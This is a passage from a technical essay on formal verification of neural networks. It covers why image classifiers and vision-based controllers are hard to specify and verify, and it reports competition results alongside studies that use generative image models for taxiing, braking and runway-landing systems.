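These counts assume that a verifier cuts every input, but it doesn't have to. It can skip inputs that have little effect, or split ReLUs instead, in which case the number of pixels no longer directly determines the number of cases. For example, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones, according to its developers' description in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

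Splitting ReLUs helps a lot in a small region around one image. Verifiers usually work with a *ball*, the set of images in which no pixel differs from the chosen image by more than a fixed amount ε. In a small ball, most ReLUs are either active throughout or inactive throughout, so they need no split. The competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, that computes bounds but never splits. On 200 instances from CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photos, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The proposers had removed the instances that simple bounds could settle, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, these networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, about 200 to 300 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

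The advantage shrinks as the ball grows, because more ReLUs can take either sign and each one can double the number of cases. If every pixel may take any value, few ReLUs are likely to keep a fixed sign, and the verifier again has to check an exponential number of cases.

Larger networks also make the search harder. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. For each network, α,β-CROWN tried to prove robustness around each of 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. An ε of 2/255 means each colour value may change by up to two of its 255 steps. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 pixel photos in 200 classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

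| Images and ε | Network | Classified correctly | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

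In the table's first pair, the wide network classifies more images correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 576 fewer images and left 775 more undecided. The extra undecided images are more than enough to explain the drop, so the wide network may be just as robust and only harder to verify. These networks also trade accuracy for robustness to larger changes. At 8/255, they misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images.

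Better algorithms continue to speed up the search. The α,β-CROWN team reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that a new technique more than halved the running time on one set of control problems. But when every split doubles the number of cases, halving the running time leaves time for only one more split.

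### No formula for a pedestrian

Even with unlimited computing time, a verifier would need a property to prove, and a property needs a precondition. For most ACAS Xu properties, the precondition is a list of five intervals, but for a network that detects pedestrians it would have to be "the image shows a pedestrian". A formula that decided this correctly for every array of pixels would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

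Engineers train networks to read images because they can't write a formula for the task, so they also have no formula for checking the network's answers. With ACAS Xu, they can check the network against the table it replaces.

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai et al., 2018) surveys the kinds of property that researchers had tried to state, and concludes that a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. It recommends specifying the whole system instead. Its example is an automatic emergency brake, in which a network detects obstacles in camera images and a controller applies the brakes. Whenever the car is moving, it must stay more than a safe distance Δ from every obstacle.

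This requirement is precise and mentions no pixels. But proving that the car meets it requires a model of how a scene becomes an image, because the proof has to connect the distance to an obstacle with the network's output. In earlier work, Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system requirement. They say these constraints indicate where to look for counterexamples but do not amount to a specification for the network.

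Some requirements compare the network's outputs with one another instead of with the truth. Seshia and colleagues list one called *semantic invariance*, which says that a car detector should give the same answer if the car in the image moves sideways or appears larger. This is useful, but a detector that always answers "no car" satisfies it. To state it for all images, someone also has to define which pairs of pixel arrays show the same car in different places, which brings back the problem of defining which pixel arrays show a car.

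Later papers largely accept this explanation. In *CAMUS* (2019), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues write that formally verifying perception "remains uncharted", notably because researchers lack relevant properties to verify. *Generate and Verify* (2020) also states that most desirable properties of perception systems cannot be formally specified. Both papers therefore use a program to generate images and define the properties to verify in terms of that program's inputs.

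*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a different way out, in which a second network takes the place of the missing formula. Suppose a network f turns camera images into driving commands, and the car should slow down at stop signs. The developers train another network g only to recognize stop signs. The property then becomes a simple condition on two outputs:

for every image x, if g reports a stop sign in x, then f commands the car to slow down

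This property can be written down for all images, so properties over all images do exist. However, a proof would show only that f agrees with g. If g misses a faded sign, f may miss it too without violating the property. f must also brake for a pattern of noise to satisfy the property if g mistakes that noise for a stop sign.

The paper suggests that regulators might one day provide such reference networks. g would then have a role like that of the ACAS Xu table in the aviation standard. The table can also be wrong, but engineers can inspect and criticize the model and the costs behind it. A reference network would be trained on labelled examples, so the evidence for it would again be a finite set of images.

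### A box full of noise

A property also needs a domain. For 784-pixel greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the obvious choice is the box [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴, which contains every such image.

Almost none of those images look like a picture of anything. In most pictures, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness except along edges. A 28 × 28 image has 756 pairs of horizontal neighbours. If the pixels are chosen at random, the chance that two neighbours differ by no more than a tenth of the range is at most 0.2, whatever the value of the first one. All 756 pairs are this close in at most 0.2⁷⁵⁶ of the box, or about one part in 10⁵²⁸. If we allow for edges by letting any quarter of the pairs differ by any amount, the share is still less than one part in 10²¹¹.

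A proof over this box would therefore apply almost entirely to noise. Most requirements could not be proved anyway, because a verifier could find a meaningless pattern that the network labels as a pedestrian. That counterexample would be genuine, but engineers would learn little from it about how the network behaves on a road. A counterexample for ACAS Xu, by contrast, is an encounter that an engineer can draw on paper.

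The large box also makes bounds useless. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) finds that if the verifier assumes only that every input lies between −1 and 1, it is difficult to get any useful result on deep perception networks, whether the verifier represents sets of values as boxes or as more elaborate shapes.

A better domain would contain only the images that a camera can produce in operation, but nobody knows where its boundary lies. An operational design domain for a landing system might specify daylight, a visibility of at least five kilometres and a paved runway. These conditions describe the scene, and a list of limits on pixel values can't express them. The same runway produces different pixels when it is wet, when the sun is low or when there is an insect on the lens. A collection of photos contains examples of such images but doesn't show how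 much they can vary.

For the same reason, the range check proposed for ACAS Xu doesn't work for images. A photo of a runway covered in volcanic ash has pixel values between 0 and 255, like any other photo, so it would pass the check.

### Robustness around chosen images

Local robustness avoids most of these problems. Someone labels one image, and the label serves as the specification for every image within a distance ε of it. This is reasonable as long as ε is too small to change what a person would see. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied the method to two neural aircraft systems developed by Boeing, one for detection and one for landing.

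This table shows how far such proofs reached in the 2026 competition. "Solved" includes both proofs and violations, and the last column gives the best tool's result.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Permitted change | Instances | Proved / violated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | Not stated | 200 | 127 / 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | Not stated | 200 | 139 / 39 | 89% |
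| Hard cases from the six classifiers above | 3,072 or more | Not stated | 1/255 to 8/255 | 60 | 27 / 11 | 63% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 | 200 | 123 / 0 | 62% |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 18 / 0 | 100% |
| YOLO object detector | 8,112 | Not stated | Not stated | 72 | 66 / 0 | 92% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15, probably in steps of 255 | 45 | 0 / 36 | 80% |
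| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera movement of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 100 | 93 / 6 | 99% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because proposers removed easy cases from several benchmarks and the sample of cases for the six classifiers is weighted towards slow ones.

The table's results for vision transformers leave out ACT, a tool that reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out nearly all instances with known violations, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal wrong proofs. ACT also returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

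Network size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62 percent of those for transformers with fewer than 76,000. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's calculations almost fixed. Transformers contain functions that are not piecewise linear, so fixing every ReLU would not make them linear. The proposers had simplified these transformers to two or three layers, and the transformers classify only about 60 percent of test images correctly.

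The traffic-sign networks restrict weights or activations to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The two better types classify more than 95 percent of German test images correctly, but no tool proved robustness around any image, even at the smallest ε. A network supplied by Collins Aerospace has the largest inputs in the competition, with 1.2 million values. That benchmark has only six instances, and tools found violations in all of them.

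### How little the balls cover

An engineer might hope to cover the operating envelope with enough balls, just as small boxes cover the range of distances and angles in ACAS Xu.

Ordinary changes to a scene take the image out of the ball. With an ε of 8/255, the largest in the table of six classifiers, each pixel can change by about 3 percent of its range. A passing cloud can change most of the image by more than that. If the camera moves by the width of one pixel, values along every sharp edge in the scene change by much more, so the next frame from a moving car will usually lie outside the ball around the current one. MetaRoom's regions are meant to contain the effect of real camera movement, but covering one centimetre along one axis would take about 500 of them.

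The number of balls also grows exponentially with the number of surfaces in a scene, even without noise. Suppose a simple scene has 20 surfaces, each of which can have any brightness from 50 to 200 on a scale of 0 to 255, independently of the others. A ball with an ε of 8/255 covers at most 17 of these 151 levels, so each surface needs nine intervals. Even if nothing moves, the whole scene needs 9²⁰ balls, or about 10¹⁹. At a millisecond each, the proofs would take almost 400 million years.

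Robustness must also fail in any ball that straddles a decision boundary, as it does for ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu table defines which advisories are permitted, but no such table defines the permitted labels for an image between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

The balls can provide a statistical estimate. If the 10,000 test images are a random sample of the images a network will receive, the 66.0 percent in the first row of the earlier table is accurate to within about one percentage point. Unlike a plain accuracy test, this estimate takes every small disturbance of each image into account. But it depends on the test images being representative, and the sample could easily miss a rare failure. Within the boxes they cover, proofs don't depend on a sample and can't miss rare failures.

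### A case in between: the life of a bearing

Image networks fail several conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which failure matters most. A network that meets some of the conditions can help separate their effects. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarizes an April 2023 report on how the agency and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

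Ladner and colleagues describe three versions of the network, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Their inputs are 400 to 800 sensor measurements from successive points in time, about as many as the pixels in an MNIST digit. Halving the range of each of 400 inputs once gives about 10¹²⁰ boxes.

The other conditions are partly met. The networks use ReLUs and are fairly small. Each measurement has a physical range, but the box defined by these ranges also contains sequences that no bearing could produce, such as a reading that jumps between extremes at every step. Nobody knows the true remaining life for every sequence, so there is no equivalent of the ACAS Xu table. But engineers can state requirements that make sense for all realistic inputs. For example, the estimate of remaining life should change little when the measurements change little, and it should fall when they show more wear.

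Seven tools in the competition solved all 62 instances for these networks, proving 45 and finding violations in 17. But the instances cover very little of the domain. The robustness instances vary 2 to 16 inputs by 5 to 40 percent and hold the rest fixed. This is because *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) replaced the global requirements with local ones around points from the test data, so that existing tools could handle them efficiently. The paper leaves calculating how much is lost by this to future work. EASA also lists scaling up to models with many inputs as a task for further research.

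Engineers can therefore state requirements for the bearing network, but its large number of inputs is enough on its own to prevent partitioning from covering the domain. A missing specification is also enough. The ten ACAS Xu properties leave most of a five-input domain uncovered because engineers have no rule for the correct output there.

For image networks, the missing specification looks like a more fundamental barrier than the number of inputs, because some proofs over a whole domain still work when there are many inputs. For example, if every weight in a ReLU network is zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output, because a higher input can't lower any of the network's weighted sums or ReLU outputs. This proof doesn't require splitting the domain into boxes, and it works as well for 800 inputs as for five. The developers of a bearing network could build in a requirement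 of this kind, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Faster solvers may also make some searches practical that are infeasible today, as they did for property 7. But neither approach helps with a pedestrian detector until someone can state what it should do for every image it may receive.

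## Attempts to give image networks a small input domain

A photo taken from a taxiing aircraft has thousands of pixels, but much of what changes from one photo to the next follows from a few quantities, such as the aircraft's position, its heading and the height of the sun. Several research groups have therefore put a model of image formation, g, in front of the network, f. The model turns physical parameters into an image, f reads the image, and a verifier treats the two as one network. The statement to prove is

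for every s in S and every z in Z, f(g(s, z)) is acceptable in state s

Here s holds the quantities that matter for the task, and z holds whatever else changes the image, such as the lighting.

This restores three of the four conditions that ACAS Xu meets. The combined network has three to six inputs in the studies below. Each physical input has a range that an engineer can justify, such as the width of a runway. If f estimates the state, s is also the reference answer, because f should return the state given to g. The fourth condition, a small network, is harder to meet because the verifier must compute bounds through both g and f.

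### A taxiing aircraft and 16,384 cells

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s. (This is a different Katz from the one behind Reluplex.) The state has two parts: the distance p from the centreline, between −11 and 11 m, and the heading error θ, between −30 and 30 degrees. A camera on the wing supplies the image, which software reduces to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The network estimates p and θ from those 128 numbers, and a simple rule sets the steering angle:

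φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

For g, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A GAN pairs a generator, which produces images, with a second network that learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator receives p, θ and two *latent variables*, numbers with no fixed meaning that allow it to produce different images for the same state. These variables are meant to capture details such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Most verifiers could not handle the original generator, so the researchers trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it.

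Cutting the ranges of p and θ into 128 intervals each gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each 17 cm by 0.47 degrees. One of them covers positions from 2.06 to 2.23 m and heading errors from 0 to 0.47 degrees. A network that estimated the state perfectly would steer between 1.5 and 1.9 degrees back towards the centreline there. The verifier computes the range that the actual network produces and proves that

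φ_min ≤ φ ≤ φ_max for every p and θ in the cell and every z in [−0.8, 0.8]²

The equations of motion then give all the cells the aircraft could enter next. A cell counts as safe if no sequence of such moves takes the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline, the distance to the runway's edge. If a cell is proved safe, an aircraft starting anywhere in it will stay on the runway, provided that g can produce every image along the way for the aircraft's state at that moment. The latent variables may take new values at every step.

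The proof succeeds for every position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and may have no room to turn back. Katz, Corso and colleagues map the safe region but do not report its share of the grid or a running time. They also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced faulty images near the ends, although the range of conditions on a real runway stayed the same.

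*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), a follow-up, reduced the overestimation. The original method computes the range of steering angles for a cell but does not record which state goes with which angle. The follow-up kept this connection and analysed two control steps as one large network. For one starting cell, the number of cells the aircraft might occupy after two steps fell from 55 to 25. The region in which the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240, or from 4.0 to 1.5 percent of the grid.

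### A braking car, from 27 percent to the whole grid

Cai and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system. One network estimates the distance to a stopped car from a 32 × 32 image, and a second sets the level of braking 20 times a second. The grid divides distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 100 × 100 cells, and the image generator has four latent variables.

Analysing one step at a time proved no cells safe, even for a car that was almost standing still 60 m away. A slow car moves much less than one cell in a step of a twentieth of a second, but the analysis rounds each result outwards to whole cells, so the car can appear to advance a full cell per step until it hits the obstacle. Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. Running the controller only five times a second cut the undecided share from 38.7 to 3.5 percent, but made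 slightly more cells unsafe.

Most recently, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided every cell of the greyscale problem in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They did this mainly by adding a search backwards from the collision, which accounts for 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs. For colour images, they replaced the GAN with what they call a world model, a network of about 29,000 parameters whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees.

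| | Cai and colleagues, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | GAN | The same GAN | World model |
| Latent variables | 4, without physical meaning | 4, without physical meaning | Height of the sun |
| Proved safe | 2,669 cells | 6,536 cells | 4,677 cells |
| Shown to contain a collision | 3,463 cells | 3,464 cells | 3,498 cells |
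| Undecided | 3,868 cells | 0 | 1,825 cells |
| Computing time | 374 GPU-hours | 1,043 GPU-hours | 550 GPU-hours |

All but three of the undecided colour cells had yet to be analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The collisions provide little information about the networks. With the model's constants, full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², so a car moving at speed v needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 32 percent of the state space, the obstacle is closer than that and no controller could avoid it. The 3,464 unsafe cells make up a slightly larger share of the grid, 34.6 percent, partly because one bad state makes the whole cell count as unsafe.

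The network that reads the image still limits what is practical to verify. The colour result uses a small convolutional network to estimate distance. The benchmark's original network uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, and has 1.73 million parameters. With about ten GPU-hours for each design, the verifier proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the attention network. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 m compared with 0.17 m for the attention network.

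### Deriving the image from geometry

A learned generator can miss things in ways that are hard to predict. When the scene is simple enough, an engineer can instead calculate the image from the laws of perspective. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft approaching a runway. It represents the runway as two lines 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. Each pixel in the 16 × 16 camera image is 1 if one of the lines crosses it and 0 otherwise.

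They wrote this camera as a ReLU network with hand-calculated weights. Perspective requires dividing by distance, which no ReLU network can do exactly, so they describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. In those coordinates, testing whether a line crosses the edge of a pixel comes down to comparing signs. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when

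|a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0

and each absolute value takes two ReLUs, as in the example ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The camera needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 in total. The controller behind it has only two layers of 128 units.

The verifier divided the three image coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 regions and took 76 seconds per region on average. At that rate, the whole domain takes about three and a half days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller is safe, but they checked only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe combination of distance, altitude and pitch over 20 steps of a tenth of a second each. The model also has no noise, ground texture or other markings.

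Four years later, the same group removed some of these limits. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, model any flat object made of polygons and let all six parameters of the camera's position and orientation vary. Their network estimates these six numbers from a black-and-white image. They run it on a grid of camera poses and add a limit on how much its error can grow between grid points:

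error ≤ (δ + η)(L_g L_f + 1) + L_f n + ε

The grid spacing is η, and the largest error on the grid is ε. L_g limits how fast the image can change, and L_f limits how fast the network's output can change. Two poses may produce the same image if they are at most δ apart. The term n allows for a real image that differs from the model in up to n² pixels.

They applied the formula, without noise, to a road sign and to runway markings on a 30 × 10 cm model. The last row below gives the largest error, in straight-line distance, of a program that ignores the image and always returns the centre of the permitted region.

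| | Road sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Grid poses | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| Median error in tests | 57 mm, 1.7° | 128 mm, 2.5° |
| Largest error on the grid | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Certified bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |
| Always returning the centre | 816 mm, 45° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

The bound for the sign is informative, but the bound for the runway is worse than one obtained without using the image, even though the network is usually accurate.

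Both bounds may also be too small. Santa Cruz and colleagues set L_g to 1. The formula measures the difference between two images as the square root of the number of differing pixels, so this value means that turning the sign by 5 degrees changes at most 25 pixels. At the far end of its range, the sign is about 125 pixels wide. By a rough calculation, turning it 5 degrees in the image plane changes several hundred pixels. No finite L_g can hold at every scale, because an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel in a black-and-white image. The proof would therefore need a separate limit on how many pixels can flip within one grid step.

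The pipeline also has a detector that decides whether the markings are in the image. It takes the estimated pose, generates the images for all grid poses within the error bound and looks for a match. If the step between poses were small enough that no image was skipped, a noise-free image of the markings would always produce a match. This guarantee depends on the same assumption about L_g.

### Rendering a whole scene

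Polygons can draw a painted runway well enough, but a street needs more detail. A renderer that uses a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real place can draw much more detail, and its inputs are still the camera's position and orientation. However, it is hard to bound the image over a range of camera poses. Santa Cruz and colleagues describe two approaches from earlier geometric work. One divides space into regions where the camera's image stays the same. The other computes an *interval image*, which gives the lowest and highest value for each pixel.

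An interval image is easy to pass to an ordinary verifier, but it loses the relationships between pixel values. If a small camera movement shifts a one-pixel white stripe from pixel A to pixel B, each of the two pixels ranges from black to white, so the interval image also includes pictures with no stripe and with two stripes. This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic again, and the remedy is the same as before, to split the range of camera poses into smaller pieces. In a detailed scene with many sharp edges, the pieces may have to be as small as the camera movements in the competition's MetaRoom benchmark.

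A reconstruction is also limited to one place. Varying the camera pose does not add rain, a parked truck or a different airport. Each of these needs its own parameter and a model of how it changes the image.

### Whether real images match the model

Every proof about f(g(s, z)) carries a condition. Let C(s, e) be the image that the real camera takes in state s and environment e. The proof applies to the real system if

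for every s in S and every e, there is a z in Z with C(s, e) = g(s, z)

Taken literally, this condition almost never holds. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. That surface has zero volume in the space, like the region covered by the ACAS Xu property that fixed the intruder's heading, and a little sensor noise moves a real image off it. A usable proof therefore has to cover every image within some distance r of the surface, and someone has to show that real images stay within r.

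Katz, Corso and colleagues measured this distance for their generator by using a verifier to find the closest image it can produce to each of the 10,000 training images. The share of training images within a chosen distance is the generator's score for *recall*, or how much of the real variety it covers. With this measure, they found that a rival generator had learned to draw only the gaps between centreline dashes. But the measure uses training images, and the safety proof includes no margin for the measured distances. They left combining the generator with pixel noise to future work.

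Akinwande and colleagues compared image models on frames they had held out of their own training. The table gives the root-mean-square error per pixel, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Image model | Parameters | Error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.85 |
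| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.90 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.45 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.71 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.49 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.82 |

The only braking problem with a verdict for every cell uses the greyscale GAN, which has the lowest similarity in the table. Akinwande and colleagues observe that the braking GANs match the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure. The comparison may somewhat underrate these GANs, since their training images are unpublished and may have looked different from the test frames. Even so, if the images in the proof barely resemble a road, a verdict for every cell is weak evidence about a car.

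Adding a margin would be difficult even with the better model. The colour world model's typical error is 0.118, almost four times 8/255, the largest pixel change in the robustness results for the competition's six image classifiers. The margin would also have to cover the worst error, which is larger. All these test frames come from simulators, so the errors do not include the difference between a simulator and a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

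The pixel budget n in the geometric method builds a margin for wrong pixels into the proof. For the runway network, L_f is 0.40, so 1,000 wrong pixels would add only about 13 mm to the bound. A large object in front of the markings or a general change in lighting would exceed the budget. Santa Cruz and colleagues also tried the method on real images of the model runway, filmed in a laboratory with an event camera, which records changes in brightness. They show estimates for 12 of the 1,320 frames, and the errors in those 12 are within the certified bounds.

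The detector could warn of some such cases, because it finds no match when an image is too far from everything the model can generate. This would give an image network something like the range check proposed for ACAS Xu, a check that does not work on raw pixels. But when noise is allowed, the detector can also match an unrelated object that resembles the markings. The guarantee against false detections then requires separate evidence that no such object occurs.

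### The case for a conditional proof

Cai and colleagues concede that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they defend the method because it goes beyond simulation and testing. A simulation covers one sequence of images, while a proof covers every sequence the generator can produce, including those in which the latent variables change in the worst possible way at every step.

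In their own braking problem, random simulations in each cell had found collisions in 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. When Akinwande and colleagues finished the problem, they found collisions in 3,464 and proved the rest safe. Sampling had missed only one unsafe cell, but nobody could have known that without the proofs. Whether the proofs are worth 1,043 GPU-hours depends on how serious it would be to miss that cell and on how well the generated images match real ones.

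The method also lets engineers test the condition without running the controller, because the condition concerns only the camera and g. They can then reuse the evidence for one image model across several versions of f. The closed-loop proofs for collision avoidance similarly assume equations for how aircraft move. But a flight test can measure how far an aircraft deviates from its predicted turn in degrees per second, and the HCAS proofs hold up to a specified deviation. The learned image models have no comparable tolerance yet.

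Counterexamples depend less on the condition than proofs do. If the analysis finds a collision, an engineer can recreate the situation with the simulator or a real camera and check whether the collision happens there too. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in learned world models transfer to real systems. A proof can't be checked this way, because nothing in it shows whether a kind of image is missing.

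### Starting from a real photo

A more modest approach avoids modelling the whole scene. It starts from a real, labelled image x₀ and models only how that image changes. For brightness and contrast, the changed image is

x = a·x₀ + b

with one range for a and another for b. All the pixels change together, so the verifier has two inputs to split, however large the image is. It can therefore check a much larger change in brightness than if every pixel could vary independently. Rotation has a single parameter, the angle. Each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in x₀, with weights that depend on the angle, and the verifier bounds those weights over a small interval of angles. Enough intervals can cover a full turn.

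Some changes have no formula, such as a different style of handwriting or a face turning to one side. A generator can learn them from examples. Katz, Corso and colleagues describe earlier work that verified a classifier along line segments between two points in a GAN's latent space, to see whether its answer changed as a face turned. If z₀ and z₁ produce the two end images, the verifier checks

f(g(z₀ + t(z₁ − z₀))) for every t between 0 and 1

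and t is the only input. Distribution shift, meaning a systematic difference between the training images and those in use, also has its own benchmark in the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues.

These proofs require less trust in g, because the starting image for brightness or rotation is real, but they also cover less. Each applies to a line, a curve or a small surface through one image or between two. Rotating or brightening a photo of one runway can't produce a photo of another, so covering the operating envelope would require a starting image for every scene, which brings back the problem of covering the space with balls.

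The label also holds for only part of the range. A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so someone has to decide for each image how far the change may go. In the taxiing problem, the state determines the right answer for all 16,384 cells, but only for images that come from the generator.
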